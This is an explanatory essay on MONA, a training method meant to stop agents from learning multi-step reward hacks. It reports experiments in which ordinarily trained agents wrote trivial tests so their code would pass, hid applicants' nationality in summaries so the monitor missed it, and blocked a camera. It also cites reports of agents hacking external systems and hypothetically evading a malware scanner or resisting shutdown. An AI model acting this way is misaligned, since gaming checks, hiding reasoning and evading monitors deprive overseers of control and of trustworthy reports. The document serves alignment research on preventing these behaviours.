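Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward the environment already provides, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

Suppose the packing robot earns 1 for each box it packs. Fetching more boxes takes one step and earns nothing, but lets the robot pack five more boxes later. A purely myopic robot keeps packing, because 1 is more than 0. Under MONA, an overseer who expects the five boxes can give fetching an approval of 5, so the robot fetches them. Unscrewing the counter's cover also earns nothing at first. If the overseer sees no way for unscrewing it to help with packing, the overseer gives that action an approval of 0 and the robot has no reason to learn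 it, even if the overseer never suspects tampering.

MONA protects against tampering only because the overseer's forecast leaves out the gains from tampering. If the overseer predicted the highest achievable return exactly, the MONA objective would become the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the robot would do whatever maximises total reward, including rewiring the counter.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent's foresight can come from the reward or from optimisation. Ordinary RL relies mostly on optimisation, which credits earlier actions for later rewards. With MONA, all the foresight comes from the reward. The agent can still carry out plans with many steps, but training reinforces each step only through the reward given for that step.

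The method requires few changes to standard training. In the neural-network version, the agent completes its runs as usual. The training program then cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies the standard update. The main restriction is that the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

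A designer can also choose a horizon between these extremes. M-step myopia credits an action with M rewards, starting with its own, plus an approval for what lies beyond them:

rᴵ_i + γ rᴵ_{i+1} + … + γ^(M−1) rᴵ_{i+M−1} + approval

On this count, M = 1 is MONA and M = T is ordinary RL. (The general formula given by Farquhar and colleagues runs from step i to step i + M, which is one reward more, but their experiments count in the way used here.)

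With M = 20, the packing robot could learn to fetch boxes even without approval, because the extra boxes come within 20 steps. Over that window, the full rewiring job would still earn less than honest work (15 against 20), but finishing a rewiring job that had only six steps left would earn 1.5 × 14 = 21.

When M exceeds 1, rewards beyond the window can still affect an action indirectly. Suppose M = 2 and an agent can either work for a reward of 1 per step or spend the first step preparing, which earns 0. After preparing, it can take a reward of 3 on the second step or wait for a different reward on the third.

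- If the third-step reward is 2, the agent takes the 3. Preparing gets a credit of 3 over two steps, working gets 2, and so the agent prepares.
- If the third-step reward is 5, the agent waits for it. Preparing now gets a credit of 0 over two steps, so the agent works instead.

The third-step reward lies outside the first action's window, but it changes the second action and therefore the credit the first action receives. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of this coupling are hard to predict, but they expect it to be more benign than optimising for the whole episode.

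A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more scope for multi-step hacks, but neither is guaranteed. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between two paths at the start. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on successive steps, and the second gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. If the agent counts only the next M = 1 step of reward, it takes the first path and receives a total of 91. With M = 2, it compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and receives a total of −91. With M = 3, it takes the first path again.

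For the same reason, a short horizon can't rule out a long hack. If the preparatory steps happen to earn high reward within the window, the agent may learn them for that reward and discover the rest of the hack afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, and think a myopic agent is unlikely to stumble on a long one. That seems plausible for hacks that require many odd-looking steps, but they don't measure how often such accidents happen.

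The designer must also choose how much the agent does in one step, because MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the method's developers, recommended the largest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For example, an agent might work for an hour before an overseer judges its approach, instead of working for a day before someone scores the result.

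### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove what changes when the objective omits later rewards. In their diagram, action a_i produces a state s_i. Each state leads to a reward and to the next state, until the episode ends.

**Theorem.** When taking action a_i, an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end, whereas a MONA agent has one over s_i, rᴵ_i and rᴬ_i but not over any later state or reward.

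The proof depends on whether a path of arrows leads from the action to a reward included in the objective. Ordinary RL includes every reward, so the path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → r_j passes through every later state. MONA includes only the current reward and approval. Later states still depend on the action, but no arrow leads from them to the current reward or the approval.

A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later hack, even if it knows perfectly well how the trick would work.

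The agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself. It can gain by making the overseer overestimate an action now, for instance with a persuasive but misleading explanation. The theorem also assumes that no arrows run from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, the diagram has those arrows, and the agent again has an incentive to control later states.

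Removing a control incentive doesn't remove all influence. The definition in *Agent Incentives* leaves out side effects, so an agent may reliably change something even if it gains nothing by doing so. A packing robot might jam the counter with dust by working fast. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and a trained network may pursue something else.

*Agent Incentives* had already applied the same idea to a recommender system. A system rewarded for actual clicks has a control incentive over the user's opinions, since changing them can make clicks more likely. The paper proposes instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions earns nothing. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed.

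### Comparison with feedback on chatbot responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, has much in common with MONA because it usually gives a response no credit for what happens later in the conversation. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as currently practised is "kind of MONA already".

The difference appears in tasks with many actions. Developers would normally reward the final result and let training pass that reward back to every earlier action. Under MONA, the overseer instead judges each intermediate action by how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task. Ordinary chatbot training needs neither method when each response stands alone. MONA can also add a reward from the environment, such as one for passing tests, and use a horizon of several steps.

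Neither MONA nor the other method does anything to prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering a user to get a better rating.

MONA is also easy to confuse with process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its work. Lindner told Filan that some researchers once used "process supervision" for what is now called MONA. The term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still training on the sum of those rewards. This gives the agent an incentive to make each step look good, but also to use early steps to raise later rewards.

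In both language-model tasks, Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA agent and the ordinary agent the same rewards for each turn. The methods differed only in whether training credited the first turn with the second turn's reward. Neither agent received separate approval, because the first-turn reward already judged work that mattered only for the second turn.

### Writing tests and then code

The coding task, which Farquhar and colleagues call test-driven development, uses 649 Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent, a 2024 Google language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests on its first turn and a program on its second.

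A fixed copy of the same model scores each test 1 if it is both valid and correct, 0.3 if it is only one of these, and 0 otherwise. The average score counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program, which is the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

A calculation with invented scores shows why these rewards favour trivial tests under ordinary RL. Suppose that thorough tests lead to a 150-character program that passes 80% of them, that trivial tests lead to a 40-character program that passes all of them, and that the rater slightly prefers the thorough tests.

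| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| First-turn reward | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Second-turn reward | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Credit for the tests, ordinary RL | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit for the tests, MONA | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Even if the rater gave the trivial tests a score of zero, ordinary RL would credit them with 0.92, because the feedback on tests is too small to outweigh the gain from the easier program. Under MONA, the size of the feedback doesn't matter, because only this feedback affects the credit for the first turn.

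The experiment came out as this reasoning suggests. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agent but wrote worse programs, as judged by reliable tests that it never saw during training.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were improving, but their tests already differed. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

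Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents tried the multi-step hack during training, so lack of exposure does not explain why MONA avoided it. The single-step hack of hard-coding the expected answers sometimes occurred, although the penalty for long code discouraged it.

It is less clear why MONA's tests stayed good. Ten copies of one correct test meet the written criteria as well as ten different tests do, so a rater that judged only correctness would reward both equally. When Filan asked about this, Lindner said that the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests at the start, and that the rater probably scores more comprehensive tests higher although its instructions mention only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary RL pushes the agent towards trivial tests and that MONA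 removes this push, but weaker evidence that MONA would correct an agent that already tended to write trivial tests.

The prompt is another complication. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at problems like these, which left little for training to improve, so Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was "a bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt affected exploration in subtle ways.

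The rater received no such instruction, so the overseer was in effect more capable than the agent. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for the opposite case, where the agent is more capable than its overseer. They expect the same result with a model that has had little training in coding, since checking one test is easy. That expectation is reasonable for short Python problems, but it may not hold for work that is hard to check.

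### Loan decisions and concealed information

In the second task, the agent reviews invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that a forbidden piece of information, the applicant's nationality, would be very useful:

1. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise.
2. They reversed a random 30% of these decisions.
3. They made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English.

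Cash flow therefore predicts the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. An agent earns 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. It can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by using cash flow alone, or 1 by using nationality.

On its first turn, the agent summarises the application. A monitor, another copy of the model, reads the whole output and deducts up to 1 point if the summary mentions or hints at nationality. On its second turn, the agent sees only its summary and decides whether to accept.

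Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent reached a score of about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored well above that and was close to perfect by the end. The monitor almost never penalized either agent, and average penalties were below 0.002. The ordinary agent had learned to pass on the nationality through the wording of its summaries without mentioning it.

To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would now get every decision wrong, and one that ignored it would score as before. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

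The MONA paper also tested whether the hack needed both turns by giving the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well with the ordinary agent's summaries as the agent did, so the agent had apparently found wording that swayed any reader. Later the agent did much better than the copy, so it had learned to write and read its summaries in a coordinated way. Both versions of the hack depend on crediting the summary with the reward for the decision, which MONA does not do.

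MONA removes the reward for hiding nationality in the summary, but the second turn is still rewarded for finding it there. Filan suggested that summaries might differ slightly by nationality because of chance associations in the model, in which case the second turn would earn more by picking up those differences. Lindner agreed that stronger training might produce this effect, and thought it more likely here, where one yes-or-no fact is enough, than in a task that requires hiding more information.

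The short horizon also did less harm in this task than it would in most. The MONA agent's first-turn reward did not encourage it to include useful facts, because the monitor checked only for nationality. The summaries were still good enough, since each application contained only a few facts and the summary had no length limit. Lindner expected that long applications and short summaries would have reduced performance unless the overseer also judged whether the summary was informative.

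### An accidental reversal

In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it indirectly.

They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training, perhaps because of earlier safety training. An agent that never writes "Welsh" can't learn that writing it would increase its reward, though it can still learn that slight changes in wording improve its decisions.

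The accident makes the loan task poor evidence that training against a monitor causes concealed reasoning, because the same concealment appeared when the penalty was a bonus. The task is still evidence that ordinary RL can produce concealed reasoning.

The reversed run also shows that incentives alone don't predict behaviour. An agent that stated the nationality openly could have earned up to 1 more from the monitor while still making perfect decisions. The agent passed up that reward because of a habit it had before training. The worry for MONA is that a model that starts with a habit of hacking might keep it after the incentive is removed. The third environment includes a test of this.

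### A camera and two boxes

Camera Dropbox takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and episodes last at most 50 steps. A second box therefore offsets 100 steps of delay, so the hack gives a higher return whenever the agent can complete it before the episode ends.

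Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer with an expert policy that always pushes in exactly one box. The approval for an action is the return this expert would expect from the resulting state. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the expert would still push in only one box. It usually earns less, because it wastes steps. They added random noise to the approvals to represent an imperfect overseer.

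They then varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent hacked first from starting positions where the hack was quick, then from more and more of the others.

With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed. A step towards the hole and a step away from it differ in value by only about 0.02, so the noise can easily hide the difference. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this, because the reward for the first box then fell within it. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour despite the noise. More noise raised the lower end of this range, since the agent had to plan further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. The horizon at which hacking began hardly changed, because it depends on how many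 steps the hack takes.

Three variations support this explanation:

- **No approval.** The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.
- **Larger grids.** Both the intended behaviour and the hack required longer horizons, and the overall pattern stayed the same.
- **Harder hacks.** In a version with four boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking.

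The designer of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they could not read a safe horizon off such a chart. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend a conservative estimate.

The sweep also leaves out how steps interact when M exceeds 1. It used value iteration, which finds the best M-step plan from each state and assumes that later actions will follow that plan. If a neural network were trained on M-step credit, the credit for each action would depend on the network's own later actions, which are trained on different windows. The chart therefore may not reliably predict how a network would behave at a horizon of 5 or 15.

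Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO at a horizon of 1 and compared them with ordinary PPO. In results averaged over ten runs, the ordinary agent learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent, trained at the horizon of 1, learned to push in one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that the hacking rates in Farquhar and colleagues' released data were 91.5% for ordinary PPO and 0.0% for MONA.

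One experiment started PPO from a policy that always hacked, to test whether MONA can remove an existing habit. In all three runs, the agent trained with MONA unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed from scratch. This rules out the explanation that MONA works only by keeping the agent from ever trying the hack.

The result probably depends on the hack earning less approval than the alternative. Each step the agent spends blocking the camera slightly lowers its expected approval, so training discourages the behavior. In the coding task, a rater that judged only correctness would not discourage the hack.

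### How far the experiments reach

Both language-model tasks have only two turns, so the only possible horizons are 1, which is MONA, and 2, which is ordinary RL. All the evidence about intermediate horizons comes from the grid, which uses no language model and takes the overseer's judgements from a policy that can already do the task. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic settings first, but found it very hard to get multi-step RL working on language models, with or without MONA.

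They also worked hard to make hacks easy to observe and to get them to appear in simple training. Lindner described the tasks to Filan as models of particular kinds of misalignment, and accepted the criticism that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The experiments therefore show what each method does when a rewarding multi-step hack is available, but not how often such hacks arise in ordinary training.

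A fourth environment gives some idea of how unreliable the effect can be. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for each auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each agent was guaranteed the higher limit in half of the auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on one auction at a time to compete up to their limits, and agents trained on the whole series to learn to take turns winning at very low prices.

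The agents trained on the whole series tried cooperating, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always drifted back to competing, as the MONA agents did. The researchers blame the training set-up, which had longer episodes than the other language-model tasks and updates from more than one agent. Since ordinary RL never settled on the hack, the comparison gives no evidence about whether MONA would have prevented it.

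## How approval is built and what it costs

In the MONA experiments, approval was easy to produce. An automatic rater scored the language models, and an ideal expert scored the grid agent. But in a real system, the overseer has to predict how useful an action will be, and some ways of predicting this bring back the incentive to hack.

### Why approval can't depend on results

The overseer should approve an action based on how good it seems for the future, "without checking what actually happens", as Farquhar and colleagues wrote when they announced the method. Suppose the packing robot has 50 steps left, so that honest work earns 50 and rewiring the counter earns 60. If the overseer waits until the end and approves each action according to what followed, unscrewing the counter's cover gets high approval because it led to 60. Training still credits the action only with its own approval, but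 that approval now depends on the later rewards, so the robot learns to tamper.

This rules out some common ways of scoring steps automatically. For example, a program can score a step in a half-finished solution by sampling several completions from that point and counting how many reach the right answer, but that score depends on outcomes.

Approval can come from many other sources, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest hand-written rules, models trained on people's preferences, and language models that look for signs of sound reasoning. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer judges it, though this makes single-step hacks more likely.

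The overseer can safely see an action's immediate result. A MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state its action produces, so showing that state to the overseer creates no incentive to control later ones. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, a team member recommended showing the result when agents operate a computer. An inattentive overseer might otherwise approve a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent should be booking a table, then see the wrong page and approve going back.

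### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions, roughly from safest to least safe. Each is applied here to the packing robot as it unscrews the cover with 50 steps left.

1. **The overseer forecasts how it would finish the job itself.** It would go back to packing, so it expects 49 boxes, one fewer than if the robot had kept packing. The robot has no incentive to begin a plan that the overseer couldn't complete. This excludes useful plans as well as hacks.
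2. **The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching the agent do so.** Judging a plan is easier than carrying it out, so this allows more ambitious plans. The robot still has an incentive to make unscrewing the cover look useful. Farquhar and colleagues expect this construction to be the right choice in many cases, and used it for their language-model tasks.
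3. **The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a market.** The predictor may foresee the 60 and report a high number without mentioning the rewiring. The incentive to hack then returns, and the overseer doesn't know it.
4. **The overseer finishes the job, in an accurate simulator or for real, and approves according to the reward it gets.** A hack that the overseer would never complete earns nothing. But the robot could leave the wires so that an overseer who replaces the cover connects them wrongly. It has an incentive to steer the overseer into completing the hack.
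5. **The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the overseer approves according to the consequences.** If the simulator includes the counter's wiring, the full incentive to tamper returns. If it leaves the wiring out, the robot gains nothing by exploiting it. Ordinary RL inside the simulator would have much the same effect.
6. **The agent finishes the job for real, and the overseer adds up the rewards.** This is ordinary RL, with all its incentives.

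The danger depends on what the overseer understands as well as on how much it can predict. Filan pointed out that an overseer that doesn't foresee the reward from a hack won't approve the preparation, and one that sees the whole plan can reject it. The danger arises when the overseer foresees a high reward but not how the agent will get it. In Filan's example, an agent sets up a separate program or company with a sensible goal. The overseer can predict that the program or company will meet the goal, but not that it will do something bad to get there.

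Lindner thought a human overseer would rarely be in this position. He agreed that the example lets the final outcome influence the approval, and said the team had no general way to prevent this. The problem seems more pressing for agents that routinely delegate work to other programs.

### When a frozen model finishes the job

Farquhar and colleagues tested one risky way to build approval in the loan task, where the agent first summarises an application and then decides on it. They had a frozen model, which training no longer changes, read each summary and make the decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still had an optimisation horizon of one step.

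Since the frozen model never learns, the agent can't develop a private code with it, but the agent can learn which wording influences it. A neutral summary lets the reader use cash flow and earns 0.4 on average, while a summary slanted according to nationality can earn up to 1. Slanting the summary can therefore increase the approval reward by as much as 0.6.

The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on that tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed. Approval from an ordinary rater did not have this effect.

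The paper describes the result as a return of multi-step reward hacking, but elsewhere it treats swaying an untrained reader as closer to a single-step hack, because the summary is mostly what sways the reader. Under either description, the experiment is good evidence that a one-step horizon does not prevent reward hacking when approval is based on outcomes.

In Camera Dropbox, a similar construction caused no hacking, because the agent could not get the expert to push in a second box. Together, the two results suggest that simulated outcomes are less safe the easier the simulated overseer is to steer, and a language model that responds to tone is easy to steer.

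### The trouble with prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. The MONA paper and the announcement both list such markets among the acceptable but laborious sources of approval. Later in the paper, Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without saying that the agent is cheating.

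A reader of the announcement objected to using markets, and one of the team agreed that individual people would then no longer understand the agent's strategy. In his interview with Filan, Lindner also accepted that a market could fail if some traders foresaw the hack.

The inconsistency comes from the rule itself, which bans observed outcomes but allows forecasts of them, including market prices. Traders make money by predicting the outcome correctly, and the most accurate forecast includes the gains from hacking, so a perfect market would recreate ordinary RL. The ban is therefore too weak on its own, and the overseer also needs to know why a forecast is high.

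### Learning the approval from data

The ideal expert in Camera Dropbox is available only because the task is so small. Heath, an independent researcher, tried replacing it with a learned overseer. The comparison figures come from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from new runs:

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
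| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The learned overseer has two simple classifiers. One estimates the chance that an action belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the chance that it belongs to a hack. Approval is the first estimate minus the second. Heath varied how much data the classifiers had, how their probabilities were calibrated, and whether the optimisation horizon was one or four steps. None of the learned-approval runs returned to heavy hacking.

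The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, so if the training steps are moves on the grid, 1,536 of them are about 31 full-length episodes. The agent rarely managed to push in one box, and hacking is harder because it requires blocking the camera and then pushing in two. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might produce either better behaviour or more hacking. Most settings also had only one run.

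A fairer test would compare learned approval with ordinary RL after the same 1,536 steps. If ordinary RL had not learned the hack by then either, we could not attribute the zero to the approval.

One of the classifiers also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of hacking, which MONA is meant to do without. The pilot shows that learned approval can be used in the method and tested with few resources, but not whether it would remain safe once the agent became competent.

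### Foresight against hindsight

Some researchers want overseers to see more of the consequences of an AI's actions. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome of the AI's action before they score it.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a flawed bread recipe will work, and the user likes the answer and rates it highly. A rater who first saw a simulation of the flat loaf would give the answer a low score. MONA does not correct for this flattery, because it is a single-step hack.

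Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight gives the agent a reason to shape the outcome the rater will see. Their experiment with the frozen model is an example. For strongly superhuman systems, they prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and address flattery through scalable oversight, which gives overseers tools or AI assistance to help them judge better.

A simulation has one advantage over waiting for the real outcome. Filan imagined an AI that makes a mildly toxic chemical which leaves people pleased with it. Lindner replied that someone who saw a simulation of this would be more sceptical than someone who had already taken the chemical.

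The choice depends on which error is more likely. Hindsight seems better for a chatbot whose answers stand alone and whose raters often misjudge them. It looks much riskier for an agent that acts over many steps and can influence the simulation, the sensors or the rater.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues describe that proposal as having a similar target to their own approval, which they turned into a formal objective and tested. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, which also guides an agent with something other than its own future reward but relies on stronger assumptions. The practice of giving feedback on each step comes from process supervision.

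Earlier studies of robots and programs trained by people found that human feedback often already accounts for future consequences, and that an agent can learn from it myopically. Another group combined a short horizon with a heuristic estimate of future value. Their method is formally close to MONA, but they used it to speed up learning.

In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, one member of the team traced the idea to Christiano and Uesato. He saw the paper's contribution as stating the idea rigorously, separating it from other methods called process supervision, and testing it.

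### What a MONA agent cannot learn

An agent trained on approval can outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval is the value V_π(s′) that an expert policy π would achieve from the next state. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest

r(s, a) + E V_π(s′).

The expert's own choice scores V_π(s), so the agent's choice scores at least as much. Farquhar and colleagues use a standard policy improvement theorem to prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

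This improvement has a limit. Suppose a Go expert wins 60% of games after their usual move and 65% after another move. The agent learns the better move. But it rejects a move that would win 90% of games with perfect play afterwards if the expert would win only 40% from there.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its reward, winning the game, was exactly what its designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues think this move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

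Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators seemed to grasp some of its point, so a top player might have given it reasonable approval. Some AI-discovered opening moves are better examples, because people see their value only after playing out about ten more moves. A ten-step optimisation horizon might recover many of these, but it would also allow ten-step hacks.

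Lindner expected that MONA could still reach a significantly superhuman level at Go, since people can recognise more good moves than they can invent. He made the same argument about research, where he often thinks a student's proposal is excellent although he would not have come up with it. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to measure how much this helps. The test would be valuable because Go has a reliable reward, so it would show the full loss in performance from giving up long-range optimisation.

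The existing experiments can't measure that cost, because the tasks were built so that the measured reward would conflict with what the designers wanted.

The loan task gives some evidence against another possible objection, that the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. The agent and its rater were the same model, yet the agent made better decisions after training than the model did at the start. However, part of the improvement came from the reward for correct decisions, which no AI judge supplied.

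### The size of a step and the price of judging it

A natural step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too short for the agent to cause a catastrophe and short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. A step may be a long stretch of work for a weak agent, but it may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short.

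Small steps take a lot of work to judge. A commenter on the announcement imagined an agent that takes actions of about ten tokens each, with three models debating each action for 10,000 tokens. The debates would produce 1,000 times as much text as the agent. A team member replied that a step could contain perhaps 100 such actions, which would reduce the ratio to about 10. They added that a weak agent needs only an ordinary human or language-model overseer.

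Myopic training saves some computation, but Lindner told Filan that the effort of producing the approval probably outweighs this saving. MONA may also need less data, since in some experiments agents trained with it found good first steps sooner and then explored from better positions.

Better oversight would allow larger steps. Lindner suggested combining analysis of what a model could do in a given time with tests of how well the overseer judges work of that length. Filan noted that no step is short enough to prevent flattery.

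### Whether current systems need it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because agents were too weak and worked in low-stakes settings. They recommended better monitoring first, since developers could usually still correct a model before it did serious damage.

They expected this to stop working as agents improved. In their example, an agent trained to make money learns to send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then use ordinary RL to penalize the agent for triggering the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Even in 2025, they advised against full-horizon RL with a monitor's score in the reward, unless the developer was willing to accept hidden reasoning.

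By late 2026, agents were no longer weak or confined to low-stakes work. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) writes that agents developed by OpenAI and by Anthropic had hacked external systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blames training that relentlessly optimizes imperfect metrics.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, traces the Hugging Face attack to a similar cause and argues that better monitors don't remove it. If breaking a rule adds 0.3 to an agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 1, breaking the rule increases expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 15%, but further training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum concludes that improving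 the monitor helps but leaves developers in a contest where even one loss may be unacceptable.

This weakens the advice to rely on monitoring first, but doesn't establish that MONA is the right alternative. MONA would remove the credit for preparing a violation over several steps, such as disguising code before sending it. It would do nothing about a forbidden action that brings an immediate reward. There is also no evidence that it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

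No laboratory appears to have publicly reported training a deployed agent with MONA, although ordinary chatbot training on single responses resembles it. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, one team member wrote that the core group had moved on to other projects and hoped others would test the method on realistic tasks. This team member declined to speculate about why companies had not adopted it, but did not take this as evidence that it would fail.

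The 2025 view that current systems are too weak to need MONA is out of date. However, the published experiments don't show how to produce good approval for long tasks or how much performance a laboratory would lose by adopting the method. The stronger case now is for testing both on capable agents before relying on MONA.

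## Whether short-horizon training produces short-sighted agents

MONA removes a training incentive, but a trained network may still plan over a longer horizon than it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model's character may lead it to pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

Under MONA, the packing robot learns to fetch boxes that it will pack later, so its actions serve a distant end even though its optimisation horizon is one step. This behaviour doesn't show whether the robot itself pursues that end. It may fetch boxes only because fetching earns approval, or it may aim to pack as many boxes as possible. The two kinds of robot act alike as long as the overseer approves of whatever packs the most boxes. If the overseer instead approves of shutting down for the night, a robot that seeks approval shuts down, while one that aims to pack boxes has a reason to resist.

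### What next-word training teaches

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text. The score for each prediction depends on one word, yet the resulting models write coherent essays and working programs. One explanation is that people planned the training text, and a model that imitates each next word well enough would reproduce the results of their planning even if it had no foresight.

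Training also gives the model some reason to prepare for later words. At each word the model computes a set of internal numbers, and later predictions can draw on them. Training adjusts the earlier computations to improve the later predictions, so their optimisation horizon is longer than one word. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, uses this as a warning. Someone who called each word an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to think further ahead. (The text itself is fixed during this training, so a model can't improve its score by steering the text towards something easy to predict.)

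Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much this preparation for later words matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They trained a small model, GPT-2, normally and then trained a "myopic" version with the adjustments from later words blocked. The prediction error was 3.28 for the ordinary model and 3.40 for the myopic one, compared with 5.33 for a model that could see only the current word. Most of what helps with later words therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the next one.

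That depends on the task. Wu and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the model reads random numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one. Occasionally it must instead add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. This is too much for a small model to do at once, so it does better by computing each sine as the number arrives. When the sum came up on 1% of steps, a stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model stored the sines anyway and had an error of 0.096. The myopic model had an error of 1.10, not far below the 1.26 it would have gotten by always answering zero. In natural text, the benefit of preparation grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

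Preparing information is weaker than planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation both causes the word and shapes the words before it. One test asks models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, the model must already anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest versions always chose "a". Deleting the model's internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped medium-sized models that had failed.

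Evidence is mixed on how common it is for language models to plan a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme and built the line towards it. The larger Qwen-3 models they tested completed rhymes more than half the time but seldom shaped the line in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal states of models in three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information at the line break. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models.

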